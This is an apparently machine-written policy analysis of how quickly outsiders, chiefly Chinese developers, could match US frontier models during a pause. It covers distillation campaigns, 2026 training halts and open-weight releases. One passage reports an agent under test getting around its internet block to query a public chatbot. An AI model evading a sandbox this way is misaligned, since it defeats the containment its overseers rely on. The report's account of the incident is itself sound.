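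Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. His worry is weak, indirect evidence that Chinese developers may not have had anything as good, since a security minister would hardly advertise it if they did. OpenAI says in a cybersecurity plan that frontier hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long.

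Kimi-K3 caught up in either one month or five, depending on the tests. Moonshot published 35 results, and by scaling01's count Kimi-K3 beat the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and the 37-day-old Claude Fable 5 on 12. It matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that could speed up an outsider's own research. But 24 of the 35 tests covered images or work with software tools, and none covered hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. The table uses the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best American model that Kimi-K3 had clearly passed was GPT-5.3-Codex.

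### How well the precedents apply to a pause

In all of these cases, leaders kept releasing better models that followers could learn from. This matters most for the long intervals. By the time Meta had an open-weight match for GPT-4, it had seen more than a year of newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But if OpenAI had stopped after o1-preview, DeepSeek would have lost very little, since it had a comparable preview within ten weeks. The short intervals are therefore the better guide to a pause, at least when the follower already has the compute it needs.

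The table also leaves out developers who tried and failed. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, set out to replicate GPT-3 and ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters trained on about 30 percent of GPT-3's compute. Cottier knew of only one other clear attempt at replication, Meta's, but developers who give up early rarely publicize it. Averaging only the successes therefore makes catching up look quicker and more certain than it is for a typical follower.

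For a pause, though, the fastest follower matters more than the typical one, because a single outsider reaching the frontier would end the coalition's lead. Many of the fastest followers in the table would probably be inside the coalition. DeepMind, Google and OpenAI account for three of the eight rows, and Meta for two more. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies carried on, we could learn little from those five rows about how long the pause could last.

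There are few Chinese cases, but the intervals have become much shorter. Tsinghua University and Zhipu released GLM-130B in August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3, and Cottier thought it was probably the better model. Other Chinese developers had trained models of GPT-3's size sooner, but none had clearly surpassed it. DeepSeek later took four months to match o1-preview, and Moonshot took about five to pass GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, Chinese companies had become more skilled and had begun to concentrate on language models. They also had much more to learn from, because American companies were selling access to their best models worldwide. We can't tell from the record alone how much each of these changes shortened the intervals. They have quite different implications for a pause, because outsiders would keep their skills but would have no new American models to learn from.

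The answer can also depend on what counts as "comparable." When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it reported a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-4's 86.4 percent. Google got that score by having the model reason through each question 32 times. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent when Google gave it five worked examples and a single try, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. On that comparison, Google had not yet caught up after nine months.

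Outsiders would also be slower during a pause if the coalition stopped with stronger models still unreleased. The followers in the table knew what they were trying to match because the leader had announced it, but these outsiders would be unsure which of the coalition's methods had worked. Google's slow start after GPT-3 suggests that such uncertainty can delay even a rich company by many months. The effect would be smaller if the coalition had already published test results, or if its staff told outsiders what had worked.

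### The interruptions of 2026

Companies withheld models or stopped training several times in 2026 while their rivals carried on. These episodes are closer to a partial pause than anything in the table, so they may show whether rivals gained ground.

Some of these interruptions affected only sales. One was Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. Another began on June 12, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order within three weeks without giving its reasons, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

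Rivals gained commercially. While Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organizations, OpenAI was selling everyone a model with similar hacking ability. There is no sign that either interruption slowed Anthropic's research, although the June order must have inconvenienced some of its researchers. Kimi-K3 came out two weeks after the order ended and seemed to have caught up, but Moonshot must have been building it long before June. And if American companies were holding back finished models, as scaling01 suspected, part of the apparent Chinese gain was due to delayed American releases.

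OpenAI's interruptions also affected training. After discovering the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it published that statement on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and new monitoring was adding about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covered.

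One affected model was Astra. OpenAI had decided on August 7 to slow the model's development because tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The second halt followed an incident on September 20, when an agent under test got around its internet block and sent queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. The halt lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the halt was still in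 effect.

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed at least OpenAI by weeks to months (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

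Google and Anthropic narrowly overtook OpenAI that autumn, and OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic again by mid-November. The lead among these three companies changes often even when none of them stops, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have stayed in front without the halts.

Chinese developers didn't visibly gain either, though delays to their autumn releases would have hidden any benefit from OpenAI's troubles. They could also still learn from Anthropic and Google, which they couldn't do if all the American companies paused.

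The halts lasted about 25 days in total, which was probably too short to show up in test scores. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 to 27 points a year, so even a complete stop of that length would set a company back only one or two points. Kimi-K3's preliminary score had a 90 percent interval more than four points wide. If two models' scores are each that uncertain, the difference between them has to exceed about three points to be distinguishable from measurement error. A leader would have to stop for roughly six weeks at the faster rate, or nearly three months at the slower one, to fall three points behind where it would otherwise have been.

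## What outsiders gain by training on the leaders' models

Chinese developers matched American models much faster once American companies were selling access to them worldwide. The most direct way for developers to use that access to improve their own models is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. If the leaders paused, outsiders could still buy these outputs, but the outputs would stop improving. The pause's effect on outsiders therefore depends heavily on how much of their progress comes from copying.

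### How distillation works

Distillation needs a strong model, called the teacher, and a weaker one, called the pupil. The pupil has usually finished its basic training, in which it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Its developer then takes four more steps:

1. Write many prompts that call for the desired skill, such as repairing a faulty program.
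2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if the teacher shows it.
3. Discard answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run.
4. Train the pupil to predict the remaining answers token by token.

In the last step, the pupil assigns a probability p to each token of the teacher's answer, and training adjusts the pupil's parameters to reduce the sum of −log p over the answer. A token the pupil gave a 10 percent chance adds 2.3 to that sum, while one it gave a 95 percent chance adds only 0.05. Almost all the learning therefore comes from tokens where the pupil would have written something else.

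Strictly speaking, distillation means training a model to copy the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a commercial service usually see only the finished text, so Epoch AI calls it inaccurate to use the word for training on that text, though the usage remains common.

Distillation saves compute because the model being trained doesn't have to find good solutions itself. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has to write about 100 solutions before it has a good one to learn from. A teacher model that has mastered the problem can supply one in a single attempt. Distillation also saves staff time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese developers use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines.

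Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but the American companies object to other developers distilling their models without permission.

### What the pupil learns and what it misses

After building R1, DeepSeek used it to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares four of these models with R1 on three tests: AIME, a contest for strong high school mathematicians; MATH, mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions.

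| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen pupil | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen pupil | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen pupil | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen pupil | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest pupil came close to R1 in mathematics. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored just over a third as high as R1 on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four answers earns 25 percent, the largest pupil's margin over guessing was about four-fifths of R1's, and the smallest pupil's was about a fifth. Some of each pupil's ability came from Qwen's earlier training, so the scores don't show how much the pupils gained from R1.

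About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute Epoch estimates for R1. But this covers only the final step and leaves out the earlier training of the Qwen model on ordinary text. An outsider that wants to match a frontier model still has to build a large base model first.

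How much training distillation saves depends heavily on the test used to measure it. On MATH, distilled models match or beat ordinary models that had hundreds of times more basic training. On GPQA Diamond, the saving is only several-fold. Epoch distrusts the larger figure because it relies heavily on one narrow test, and looks for evidence across broader sets of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

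OpenAI's "mini" models are another clue. Judging by their speed, they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. That comparison overstates the small model's ability, because votes on short answers are a poor test of rare knowledge, and the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of it.

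From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If "severalfold" means three to five times, a developer with 10% of the leader's compute would perform as though it had 30% to 50%. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Training on a leading model's answers transfers broad knowledge poorly. The student model can learn from the leading model only what appears in those answers, and a few billion tokens of answers cover little of what a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Small student models also have less capacity to store that knowledge.

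Skill at long tasks is hard to copy for a different reason. The teacher model's outputs show what to do only in situations that the teacher got into. A student model working alone makes its own mistakes and soon reaches situations that those outputs don't cover. To learn to recover, it has to practice through reinforcement learning. Epoch, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, concludes that developers short of compute still need to build practice environments and run this training themselves.

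A teacher model can also invent practice tasks for the pupil or grade its attempts. Grading a task is often easier than solving it, so a teacher may stay useful as a grader even after the pupil has learned most of what it could by imitation.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating the company's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

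| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning with tools, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |

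The Alibaba row comes from SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report by the Washington think tank. SCSP treats all four figures as Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and as lower bounds covering different periods. Anthropic has an interest in the numbers because it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls. But it gives specific grounds for its attributions, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

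The number of exchanges with a leader's model is a poor measure of how much an outsider's model learned from it. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what was needed to distill R1. That would be about 7,700 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding tasks. Lambert thinks that many tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

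DeepSeek's total is far smaller. At the same 7,700 tokens an exchange, it would have collected little more than a billion tokens from Claude, less than a third of what it took to train the models distilled from R1. Some of those exchanges may have been unusually valuable, since Anthropic says DeepSeek got Claude to write out reasoning step by step and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Even so, the Claude campaign can't account for much of DeepSeek's strength, whatever DeepSeek got from OpenAI.

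Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign to train on Claude's outputs while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Its engineers evidently thought they would gain more by training on the newer model, and a halt would end the supply of newer models.

By September, Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, about twelve times the February total, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Better detection could explain some of the increase, and the new figure may include exchanges Anthropic had already disclosed.

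### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Anthropic takes the strongest position. It says Chinese developers have world-class talent but couldn't have stayed close without evading export controls and distilling American models. In its May paper, it estimates that stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't explain how it arrived at that range or how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation.

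tilmanr and Schaeffer, writing on December 1, divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled compute, distillation, purchased environments for reinforcement learning, espionage and returning staff, and the use of American models as research tools. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

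A pause would weaken only some of the capability that China derives from the US. Smuggled chips, for example, would keep working after American companies paused. So even if half of Chinese capability were US-derived, Chinese progress wouldn't necessarily fall by half during a pause.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, roughly estimated what went into Kimi-K3 soon after Moonshot released the model. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI alone, reproduced his estimate and argued that if it is roughly right, slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too. But the essay calls this argument speculation and says it is unclear how confident Leech would be in his figures. It also says Chinese teams have pioneered several techniques that American companies now rely on.

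Kimi-K3's strengths are consistent with distillation. Moonshot's prompts to Claude concentrated on coding, software tools and images, the areas where Kimi-K3 came closest to the American models, while it lagged in hard mathematics. This pattern is weak evidence, though, because customers pay for coding and tool use, so Moonshot would have worked hard on them anyway.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lists Chinese companies' dependence on distillation among seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper that he considers unfounded. He briefly objects that Anthropic's broad language could lead to rules that hurt American developers, and that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is poorly placed to complain. Neither objection addresses how much Chinese companies gain from distillation.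 Better evidence for his view is that DeepSeek has published original methods for making models cheaper to run and train, and that Chinese companies spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also borrow from Chinese companies by building products on their open models.

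The history of the gap doesn't show how much outsiders gain from distillation. SCSP reads Epoch's chart as showing a gap of roughly 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Kimi-K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. Most of the narrowing therefore came before Alibaba's distillation campaign, the only one with published dates, which ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026. Earlier distillation may have gone undetected, but compute and talent also changed over the same years, and reasoning models arrived. SCSP concludes that test scores can't separate the gains from Chinese research from the gains from distillation.

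Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how many months a model near the frontier gains from training on a leader's outputs. Such a study would train two copies of the same large model with equal compute and give only one of them the leader's outputs. The closest substitute is an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers, reported by The News International, that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. Ahmed's "up to nine months" probably comes from the same source. The estimate is secondhand and its method is unknown, but the researchers know what their models were trained on and had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on distillation in private.

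The analogy of two runners joined by an elastic cord can turn that estimate into distillation's share of the pull on the follower. The follower settles at the distance where the cord pulls just hard enough for it to match the leader's speed, so a cord half as strong leaves it twice as far back. If losing distillation would double the lag from 4.5 months, the middle of DeepSeek's range, to nine, distillation must have supplied half of the pull. Its share would be a third if the lag rose to nine months from six, and two-thirds if it rose from three.

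The cord stands for all diffusion from the leaders, which Gan infers supplies about 80 percent of Chinese progress. Distillation would then supply between 27 and 53 percent of the total. Both inputs are educated guesses, and the calculation assumes that the lag would stop growing at nine months, but a quarter to a half is still a reasonable working range. In that range, distillation would matter enough to change how long a pause could last, though at least half of Chinese progress would come from other sources.

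### What happens when the teacher stops improving

If American companies halted training tomorrow, Chinese developers could keep distilling the models already on sale. They would lose very little at first, because the best Chinese models are months behind and could still improve a lot by training on the existing American ones. Developers could also collect enough data, since one distillation campaign may have yielded 100 billion tokens.

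Outsiders gain less from training on a leader's model as their own model improves. Suppose the leader's model solves 80 of 100 problems and the outsider's model solves 50 of those 80. The outsider's model can then learn from 30 solutions to problems it can't yet solve. Once it solves 75 of the 80, only five such solutions are left. While leaders keep advancing, each release adds problems that only the leader's model can solve, but after a halt, fewer and fewer remain as the outsider's model improves.

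An outsider's model could still surpass an American model that has stopped improving. It could learn coding from one American model and mathematics from another, or use an American model to grade its own experiments. American models would also remain useful as research assistants, although less so as the outsider's own models became good enough to do the same work. The help would therefore fade more slowly than the gains from imitating answers.

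How long the pause can last depends partly on outsiders' access to the leaders' models during that time. The example of the runners six minutes apart also illustrates this, if we assume that distillation supplies half of the cord's pull.

| What the leader does | Minutes until the follower draws level |
|---|---|
| Stops and leaves its services open | 12 |
| Stops and ends distillation the same day | 16 |
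| Ended distillation long before stopping, so that the lag had grown to 12 minutes | 24 |
| Stops with services open, but keeps its newest 400 meters of progress to itself | 22 |

Leaving services open causes the least disruption, because companies keep their revenue and customers keep the models they depend on. It also gives outsiders the most help. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve all compute for outside customers would help them further by making the leaders' outputs more plentiful and probably cheaper, so the companies would have to be stricter about whom they served.

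Restricting access on the first day of a pause gains four minutes in this example. For real developers the benefit would probably be smaller, because outsiders could keep training for months on the answers they had already collected. They could also distill open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Restricting access well in advance gains much more time. The 24 minutes in the table combine the effects of the follower starting further back and getting less help along the way. A government that expects to want a pause in a year should therefore tighten access now.

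In the last row, the leader stops 1,600 meters ahead of the follower, but the cord is tied to the leader's last released model, at 1,200 meters. The follower reaches that model after 12 minutes, then takes another ten to cover the last 400 meters without the cord, at 40 meters a minute. If the leader had released its newest model before stopping, the follower would have covered the whole distance in about 14 minutes. By withholding its last two minutes of progress, the leader delays the follower by eight minutes.

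Real companies have often had that much in reserve, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The outsider's delay would be shorter if staff or leaked documents revealed how the hidden model worked. The delay also protects only against an outsider reaching the true frontier. If the released models are already dangerous, outsiders would match them after 12 minutes in either case.

*America First* goes further and suggests that American companies could slow their releases while continuing to improve models internally. This would preserve the American lead by slowing Chinese progress, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to train on. But it would not be a pause, because the strongest systems, the ones people fear losing control of, would keep getting stronger.

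All this applies only to an outsider that is well behind. If Google stayed out of a pause that Anthropic and OpenAI joined, it would gain little from distillation, because it is only zero to two months behind them. An American outsider further back, such as Meta, would gain more, and it would be harder to shut out because a ban on foreign customers wouldn't apply to it.

### How well the countermeasures of 2026 have worked

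When it published its February findings, Anthropic said it had built automated systems to detect distillation in its traffic, tightened identity checks for the kinds of accounts fraudsters most often exploited, and begun sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It said it was still developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. By May, the White House science office had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it.

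These measures did not stop the practice that spring. The Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic's announcement and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day over six weeks, for a total more than twice MiniMax's. Anthropic could count those exchanges, so its detection worked to some degree, but evidently not fast enough to prevent them. Moonshot still came close to the frontier with Kimi-K3 in July.

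In the autumn, by contrast, increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of what delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to the Business Times. This is the best evidence so far that blocking works, but it comes from a single unnamed source. GLM-5.5 is also designed to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4. Projects of that size run late for many reasons, and it is more comfortable to blame American safeguards than engineering trouble.

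Chip controls tightened at almost the same time. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centers requires a license for access to clusters equivalent to about 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moonshot has canceled a $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from the government and their American rivals at once. It will therefore be very hard to tell which of the two caused any delay in 2027. Chip controls may also weaken distillation, because training on a teacher model's outputs still takes compute, as Anthropic points out.

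Blocking outsiders works only as well as the least careful leader's checks. A developer shut out of Claude can switch to an OpenAI or Google model and lose little, because the three companies' models are about equally strong. Chinese companies can also learn from one another, since most of their best models are open, so one company's successful campaign can help several others. To get the longer catch-up times in the table, a coalition would have to make every member apply the same checks to its customers before each new model went on sale.

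Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers, and Lambert has argued that overly broad rules would hurt American developers, who routinely use distillation. For a pause, these drawbacks look modest next to the possible benefit. If DeepSeek's researchers are right, ending distillation completely would add three to six months to the Chinese lag. The safeguards in place by November 2026 had probably achieved only part of that, because before the chip rule took effect, Z.ai's delay amounted to weeks.

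## What open-weight releases and published research hand over

A company can close the accounts of customers who train on its model's answers, but it loses that control once it offers the model for download or publishes a paper explaining how it built the model. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so Chinese developers now get little from them through open weights. The Chinese developers get more from published methods, and a good deal from one another.

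### What comes with a downloaded model

Open-weight models save outsiders the most compute by letting them skip pretraining. When DeepSeek trained small models on R1's answers, it started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and, as Arbel and Tokson point out, from Meta's Llama. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, while R1's answers came to about 4 billion. Alibaba's training therefore accounted for more than 99.9 percent of the compute in the Qwen-based models, not counting the compute DeepSeek used for R1 itself.

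An outsider can also use a downloaded model as a teacher for training other models. Because the model runs on the outsider's own chips, nobody else can cut off access to it, and the outsider can train on its token probabilities as well as its finished text. The files also show the model's design, so a rival can build a larger model on the same plan without using any of the original parameters.

Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the parameters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the full data recipe. An outsider can therefore build on a released model but can't repeat the original training with improvements. The best open models are also months behind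 the frontier, so downloading one brings a weak outsider level with strong outsiders but hardly helps the strongest.

### A published method and a lost lead

In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Its central operation fits on one line:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

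For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. This gives each token information from the tokens most relevant to it. Earlier designs read text one token at a time, but a transformer in training can process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

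OpenAI built its first GPT model on this design a year later and had passed Google by 2020 with GPT-3. Arbel and Tokson use the episode to show how a company that publishes can help a rival overtake it. Publication can't explain the whole reversal, though, because Google had the design first and every other company could read about it too. OpenAI got ahead by training much larger transformers before Google recognized how much that would help.

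Anyone who reads about a method still has to do most of the work. Papers leave out details, so engineers run experiments to learn which ones matter. They also have to gather data before they can start the three-month training run that Epoch AI allows for. Papers that a coalition's members published just before a pause could therefore still be improving outsiders' models half a year into it.

Some methods are also less useful to developers with less compute. Epoch AI notes that the transformer saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would gain less than the leader from a similar discovery. Sometimes the valuable information is simply that an approach works, as with OpenAI's first reasoning model, and a product launch reveals this as well as a paper would.

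### Do Chinese developers start from DeepSeek?

*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, a post in the newsletter AI Proem, cites several people in the industry who said in early 2026 that Chinese companies keep up by building on DeepSeek. By their account, DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier, and the others add the later stages of training. Moonshot supposedly built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3, and Z.ai supposedly built GLM-5 on DeepSeek V3.2. One person said people at their company believed that months of experiments could still turn out worse than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

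The same people said Chinese companies buy much of the data for the later stages secondhand. An American company might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labeled examples that the seller agrees not to resell for a month or two. Chinese developers then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. If that is true, this supply would also run out during a halt, because the American companies would stop ordering new data.

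AI Proem labels the claims about individual models as unverified and gives some evidence against them. According to Nvidia's description of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot made it by training its own earlier base model, Kimi K2, on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so that step took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. This is nearly three-quarters of Epoch's estimate for all of R1's training, and far more than minor adjustments to another company's model would take.

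Kimi K2 follows DeepSeek V3's design closely, but it has about a trillion parameters to V3's 671 billion, so Moonshot can't simply have continued training DeepSeek's model. GLM-5 similarly borrowed a method from V3.2 for handling long texts, in a model of a different size. The account therefore seems right about designs but wrong about parameters. Borrowing a design saves many experiments, but the borrower still has to pay for its own training run.

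The release dates also suggest that not every lab waits for DeepSeek. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, and K2.6 was still the strongest Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of May.

During a pause, Chinese companies would go on sharing designs after American companies had stopped. This sharing is part of the outsiders' own progress, not help they get from the leaders. It also makes them harder to hold back as a group, since one company's discovery can soon improve several others' models. A forecast based on any single Chinese company's researchers would therefore underestimate how fast the outsiders would catch up.

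Americans borrow as well. Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1. Chinese open models are also widely used beyond the American products that Hsiao reported. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. If an outsider overtook the coalition during a pause and kept publishing, the coalition's members could copy its advances when they resumed. That would make losing the lead less permanent, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from the outsider's model in the meantime.

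### Who still publishes

The leading American companies publish many test results and safety findings but little about how they train their best models. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how even METR, where she works, struggled to learn more. For METR's report on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, each question it asked the companies needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could not ask them to describe their training in detail, and they could redact what they shared. Details they withheld from METR are unlikely to appear in their papers.

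Developers change their minds about open weights more often. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, then kept its next flagship closed, as *Life After Llama* describes. In August 2026, Meta released the small open Muse Glimmer models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* that Mark Zuckerberg presented American open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. By October, Lambert was listing the license terms of an open version of Muse Spark, the flagship Meta had kept closed. Baidu had already gone from closed to open, citing DeepSeek's example.

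In April, Alibaba seemed to Epoch AI to be moving toward closed releases. But in August, Alibaba opened a model from its top "Max" range for the first time, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026), *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*. The same article says xAI has opened older models while keeping its newest ones closed. Outsiders gain less from that policy because they get each model only after better ones have appeared.

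The Chinese government may soon restrict open releases. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October, the government proposed export controls that could cover models with 2 trillion or more parameters. Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

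China's draft export restrictions would exempt technology already made public through open releases or papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft also doesn't cover requests sent to models running in China, so foreign customers could still use them. Kimi-K3 would probably remain available, but a successor might not. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that China's leaders wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

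DeepSeek published a policy on December 3, 2026, that limits which models it releases for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It must approve each model separately for its online service and for download. It compares each new model with the best downloadable model and with the leading closed ones in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best downloadable one, DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. If it equals the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will release the parameters only after an analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

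During an American halt, the leading closed models would stop improving while DeepSeek's continued to, so DeepSeek's models would eventually fall under the policy's strictest rule. DeepSeek would then share less as it approached the frontier, which would slow the other outsiders but not DeepSeek. The policy also relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits, so DeepSeek would have a lot of discretion.

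### What a coalition could hold back

Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public, as CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out, so a coalition can control only its members' future releases. Alibaba says developers have already built more than 300,000 models on Qwen (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*).

A sensible rule for open weights would resemble the lowest tier of DeepSeek's policy. Members would release only the weights of models weaker than the best one already available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes similar tiers based on each model's risks. Such a rule would give outsiders no better starting point, although a weak model with a new design could still reveal that design.

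Research is harder to restrict because publishing it makes a slowdown easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could reliably tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. It therefore wants companies to publish the results of all work done with the compute they set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would have little reason to cheat, since it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would allow exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design.

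Outsiders could read those results too. In its modeling, the AI Futures Project assumes that companies put 5 percent of their compute into making models more capable, and that the published safety work advances capability as much as another 5 percent would. Half of the leaders' remaining progress would then come from work that is public by default. The leaders would be making much less progress overall, so outsiders might still learn less than they do today, but they would no longer have to infer the leaders' advances from finished products.

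The AI Futures Project goes much further in *AI 2040*, its plan for a deal in which the United States and China slow down together. Companies would make almost all their AI research public but keep their models' parameters secure. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with more secretive arrangements and gives the group's guesses about how much would leak from each.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centers | Share of new algorithms that leak |
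|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Partly redacted reports, and researchers who come and go | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost no information, with researchers confined to the site | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing, because such research stops | None |

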